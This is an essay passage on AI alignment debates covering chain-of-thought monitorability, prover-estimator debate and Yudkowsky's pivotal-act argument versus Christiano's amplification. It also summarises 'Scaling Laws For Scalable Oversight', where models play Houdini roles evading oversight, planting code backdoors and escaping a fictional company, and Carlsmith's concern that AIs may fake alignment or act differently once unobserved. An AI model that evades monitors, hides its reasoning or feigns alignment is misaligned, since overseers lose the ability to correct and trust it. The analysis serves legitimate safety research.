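Yudkowsky returned to imitation in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. In item 32, he argues that words reveal only part of the surface of human thought, so a system trained entirely to imitate them would learn an impoverished version of it, unless the system were powerful enough to contain an intelligence that works out how people think. Such a system would no longer really be imitating people.

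Today's developers combine imitation with rewards. They first train a model to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), they usually train it on long examples of written reasoning, then reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Item 32 concerns systems trained on imitation alone, so these models are not a clean test of it. The use of rewards fits Yudkowsky's claim that imitation has limits, but it also brings back the X-and-only-X problem, because the program checks the answer and not what else the model might be doing.

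Chain-of-thought monitoring is a partial counterpart to informed oversight. A person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and final answers.

The most direct way to measure how much alignment hurts competitiveness would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with alignment training, and compare what they can do. Monitoring gives a less direct measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that models are easier to monitor when they reason at greater length, which takes more computing power. They call this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Like the slowdowns Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, it applies whenever the model runs, but it gives a better chance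 of noticing misbehaviour without making the model behave better.

More training may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about what it will do next. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. The method substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately made hard to monitor, and it improved ordinary models on three benchmarks. This is encouraging for Christiano, who needed overseers to have insight into the models they train. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

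Results on mathematics problems may not apply to AI agents either. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a LessWrong post, points out that separate training for agents could give their written reasoning quite different properties, and that monitoring arguably matters more for agents.

### The cost of an honest debater

Theorists have a more exact result for debate, a method closely related to amplification. In debate, two AIs argue over an answer and a person judges. In the original version, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to check.

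A dishonest debater can use what researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that the honest debater knows is there but may be unable to locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But to identify the false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which can be impossibly slow.

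*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One AI, the prover, still splits up the claim. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right. In the example, if one of ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't reliably profit from the estimates.

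Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a small expected gain, using a number of steps that grows no faster than

*q* × 2³*q* × *n* × *d*² / *η*²,

where the exponent of 2 is 3*q*. Here *q* is the number of parts in each split, *n* the length of the question, *d* the number of rounds and *η* the extra gain the estimator allows the prover. The estimator can consult the prover's own model at every step. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the 2026 version corrects.

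The paper describes the two sides' efforts as comparable, but in this kind of theory "comparable" can still allow a very large gap. The part of the formula that depends only on *q* is 128 when each split has two parts, 16,384 when it has four, and about 10.7 billion when it has ten, so each split must have few parts. Dividing *η* by ten also multiplies the bound by 100, and long debates need a very small *η* to guarantee that the prover answers nearly every question correctly. These are upper limits from a proof, and real training might find strategies that take much less effort. Developers would also run the debates mainly during training, since the finished model can answer alone, so the extra effort threatens what Hubinger calls training competitiveness more than performance competitiveness.

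One disadvantage of using debate to make the model trustworthy is that some correct answers are lost. An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable when two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies won't overturn it. If every efficient way of splitting up a true argument is unstable, the debate rejects it, because the rules provide no way to distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. This protects the judge from being fooled, but the system loses a correct answer that a less careful developer's AI might still give.

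## Is AI that is weak enough to be safe too weak to matter?

Amplification starts with a model too weak to do much harm and builds up from there. Yudkowsky's broadest objection to plans of this kind is that a system stops being safe before it becomes powerful enough to matter. He set out the argument, which has four premises, in several items of "AGI Ruin" in June 2022.

1. A harmless system does not protect anyone from a dangerous one (item 5). Yudkowsky calls a system *passively safe* if it is harmless only because it is weak. A sponge is passively safe too, he remarks, but building one won't stop another lab from destroying the world six months later.
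2. Stopping every other developer takes a *pivotal act*, a single deed large enough to prevent anyone else from building AI that destroys the world (item 6). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required.
3. No passively safe system can perform a pivotal act (items 7 and 9). If a weak act were enough, people could carry it out today without AI. Developers must therefore run a system that could kill everyone but whose design prevents it, much as a nuclear reactor depends on its design to avoid a meltdown.
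4. People can't make the act safe by checking the plan first (item 30). The plan would rely on things the AI has worked out and people haven't, so they couldn't foresee all its results.

If all four are true, alignment has to hold in a system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky wrote that he would still accept imperfect alignment, as long as the AI carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

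These items don't mention amplification, but they apply to it directly. The early rounds are safe but have little effect on the world. At some later round the models become capable of something decisive, and from then on every round of training has to preserve corrigibility at a level where developers can't recover from a failure. Developers who use amplification still reach that level, but the method is meant to give them a trustworthy overseer by then.

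### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky had already raised this idea in his 2018 critique of amplification, which ended by listing conditions under which he would take a practical interest in the method. One was that imperfect imitations of people could be combined into a system powerful enough to perform a pivotal act, with their good intentions still governing the whole. He expected that a real project would never start if it waited for enough computing power and human data, would fail if it used weak AIs to imitate people, and would kill everybody if it used a superintelligence.

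In November 2021 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI that does alignment research. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had suggested in a debate with him that fairly narrow systems might do this work safely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a summary saying that Yudkowsky considered the idea plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky objected by email that it was "just not plausible". He argued that such a system would be dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, however narrowly the system did it, and that asking for a safely weak system that can save the world is like "asking for nonwet water". Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had earlier ranked the idea among the more plausible "miracles" people might hope for.

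Shah thought that partial measures could raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. For example, developers might build a system that only describes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Its plans could cause extinction only if they were too complicated for the people following them to see where they led. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would keep AI safe until it was capable of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answered that if the plans are for something powerful enough to save the world, having people carry them out adds little safety.

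### Does anyone need a pivotal act?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

He also rejected the idea that one act has to settle the matter. In his view, aligned AI can reduce the danger in several smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, an AI that tries to take over poorly secured computers will find few left if weaker AIs got there first.

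Christiano thought the search for a pivotal act was both unnecessary and harmful. He argued that an AI lab that could restrict the world's supply of computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to succeed, though he admitted that such a policy change would be historically unusual.

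In a separate discussion on LessWrong, Christiano said he instead wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software, manage militaries and enforce agreements about as well as unaligned AI could, so that people could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. He thought the core issue was Yudkowsky's strong scepticism about competitive alignment, and that Yudkowsky should argue about that directly instead of speculating about what a pivotal act requires.

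Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed, arguing that aligned AI would not be enough even if it were exactly as powerful as its rivals, because equal strength does not protect against attack when attackers have the advantage. If five developers can each build something able to kill everyone, a failure by any one of them could be fatal to all. Christiano compared the danger to terrorism, which he expected to become gradually easier as technology advances, while defences, laws and treaties also improve. He added that aligned AIs could do the equivalent of many years of human thinking about such problems in a few calendar years.

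So Christiano's diagnosis is only partly right. Doubts about competitiveness explain much of the disagreement, but Bensinger would want a pivotal act even if aligned AI were fully competitive. The need for one depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, which has little to do with how developers train their models.

### Climbing in small steps

The main answer to the third premise is that, with amplification, developers never have to align a powerful system from scratch. In a 2017 exchange on Facebook, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that an arbitrarily large "black box" would kill the people who used it. But he argued that developers can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they build one with an IQ of 200. The gap between the smartest aligned system and the one in training therefore stays small.

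In the best-known reply in that exchange, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris guessed at what Yudkowsky would say and gave two reasons to doubt that an aligned IQ-199 system would ever exist. First, a learner powerful enough for even the first step of amplification might already contain a dangerous optimiser with its own goals. Second, a long sequence of slightly smarter aligned agents would probably be uncompetitive, so someone else would build the IQ-200 system directly.

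Christiano answered that the first step uses a subhuman AI similar to those of 2017, so anyone who expects it to fail should be able to say what such systems can't do. Shlegeris suggested that they couldn't help much with amplification without additions such as memory and planning, and that the dangerous optimisers would arrive with those additions. Developers have since built AI agents that can plan, keep notes and do useful research, and these agents have not ended anyone's project at the first step. That is evidence against Shlegeris's first reason, though developers didn't use Christiano's method to build them. His point about impatient rivals remains untested, because nobody has run the slow sequence in competition with a fast one.

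Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the idea of climbing in steps. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight:

- in Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer among the players;
- in Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right;
- in Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program;
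- in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a fictional company.

They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess and compared it to the model's general ability. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They then calculated the chance that a chain of overseers, in which each system becomes the trusted overseer of the next, would control a system 400 points above the first overseer. With the best number of steps, the chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge in Debate who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the Debate result is barely above chance.

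Their model also shows when small steps help. Suppose that both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. Let *D* be the total gap to climb and *A* the overseer's advantage, in Elo points, over an equally able opponent. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
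|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but they also add contests, and the overseer has to win them all. Without an advantage, an overseer does worse by taking more steps. So in addition to Christiano's small gap, the overseer needs a lasting advantage over an equally able opponent, such as more time to think or being able to see the model's reasoning. Christiano's plan includes both. Even then, more steps mean more chances to fail. If each step carries a 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to about half after 69 steps.

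The success rates are limited evidence about amplification, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave, whereas amplification tries to train models that aren't inclined to, and the Guards could not inspect their opponents' internals. In three of the games, more capable models improved more as Guards than as Houdinis, but in Backdoor Code the attackers improved more. The stronger attackers there mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

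### Getting AI to do the alignment research

Many researchers now hope to use AI of intermediate ability to work out how to align more capable AI. Christiano made the basic case in a 2022 essay. He expected AI to help by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By that point, he thought, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He pictured large projects made up of many small tasks, each with quick feedback, so that no system would have to go straight from safe training exercises to something like building nanotechnology on its own.

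Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, questioned the timing in a review of Christiano's essay for LessWrong. Christiano expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, like any other researcher. In one simple model of such growth, ability *x* increases at a rate of *x*². Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Kosoy suggested that a new kind of AI, designed for self-improvement, might follow a steeper curve of the same shape. If the old curve is two years from that date when the new one overtakes it, and the new AI improves ten times as fast at the same ability, the time left for alignment research drops to about ten weeks, even though ability never jumps.

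Kosoy also doubted that AI would speed up both kinds of research equally. It may be much easier to specify a goal formally in capabilities research, where developers can measure a score, than in alignment research, and AI learns best where it gets clear feedback. (Kosoy prefers to speak of an "AI defence system" instead of a pivotal act, since this leaves open what form the protection would take.)

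This makes checking the AI's work important. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's fourth premise was probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Kosoy agreed that checking is easier and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge it. But a commenter on "AGI Ruin" mentioned translators who complain about correcting machine translations, because they have to redo all the work to find the mistakes. The commenter added that an AI can search far more widely for an answer that passes the check than its checkers can imagine, so any flaw in the check becomes something to exploit. Christiano himself counts bad actions whose harm people can't recognise for many years among the hard problems of alignment.

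The answer probably depends on the kind of alignment research the AI does. If it proposes a better way to detect lies in today's models, people can test the method on models they have trained to lie. But if it proposes a theory of why a much smarter successor will stay loyal, a decisive test requires the successor itself. The fourth premise concerns this second kind of research most.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, defended the plan in a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can transform safety research while their developers can still control them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing such drives would be fatal. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious danger with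 an AI that shapes the whole future according to its own long-term goals. But he thinks there is more room for error with an AI that does research, because it only has to follow instructions and refuse chances to go rogue. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even though it recognizes cats in an inhuman way and clever attacks can fool it.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that this settles the question. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful route that its scruples don't rule out. It might also pretend to be aligned, or behave well in testing and differently once it has a real opportunity. He calls reliance on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "extremely dangerous" and wants developers to move on from it quickly. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer an obedient AI to one that people would trust to run the world, but they expect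 attempts to build either to fail. MIRI's later statement that corrigibility gets harder to train as AIs get smarter supports their pessimism, since an AI doing research would become less reliable as its work became more valuable.

In a comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky objected to being described as someone who expects to solve alignment on paper. He thinks neither theory nor experiments on passively safe systems will be enough, and that humanity should instead "back off and augment" its own intelligence before going further. This wouldn't require anyone to use AI to perform a pivotal act, but it would require everyone to back off, which Christiano regards as a difficult political problem too.

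### Useful systems in 2026

Christiano's prediction about research has since been partly tested. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

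Christiano expected that around this point AI would also be greatly speeding up alignment research. But METR's estimate covers only how fast models are becoming more capable. If Kosoy is right about feedback, alignment research may not have kept pace.

These systems also had limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

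Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's more thorough *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered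 it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In Yudkowsky's terms, METR found these systems safe mostly because they were weak. They are also far more useful than a sponge, which supports Christiano's view that AI can contribute a great deal to research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But METR's judgement doesn't depend on the systems being aligned, so their safety record is little evidence of whether alignment would hold in a system strong enough to overpower people.

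These systems also haven't made anyone safe from other developers, the subject of Yudkowsky's first premise. Claude speeds up Anthropic's research but doesn't give the company a way to stop a rival. Anthropic even removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it contained confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".
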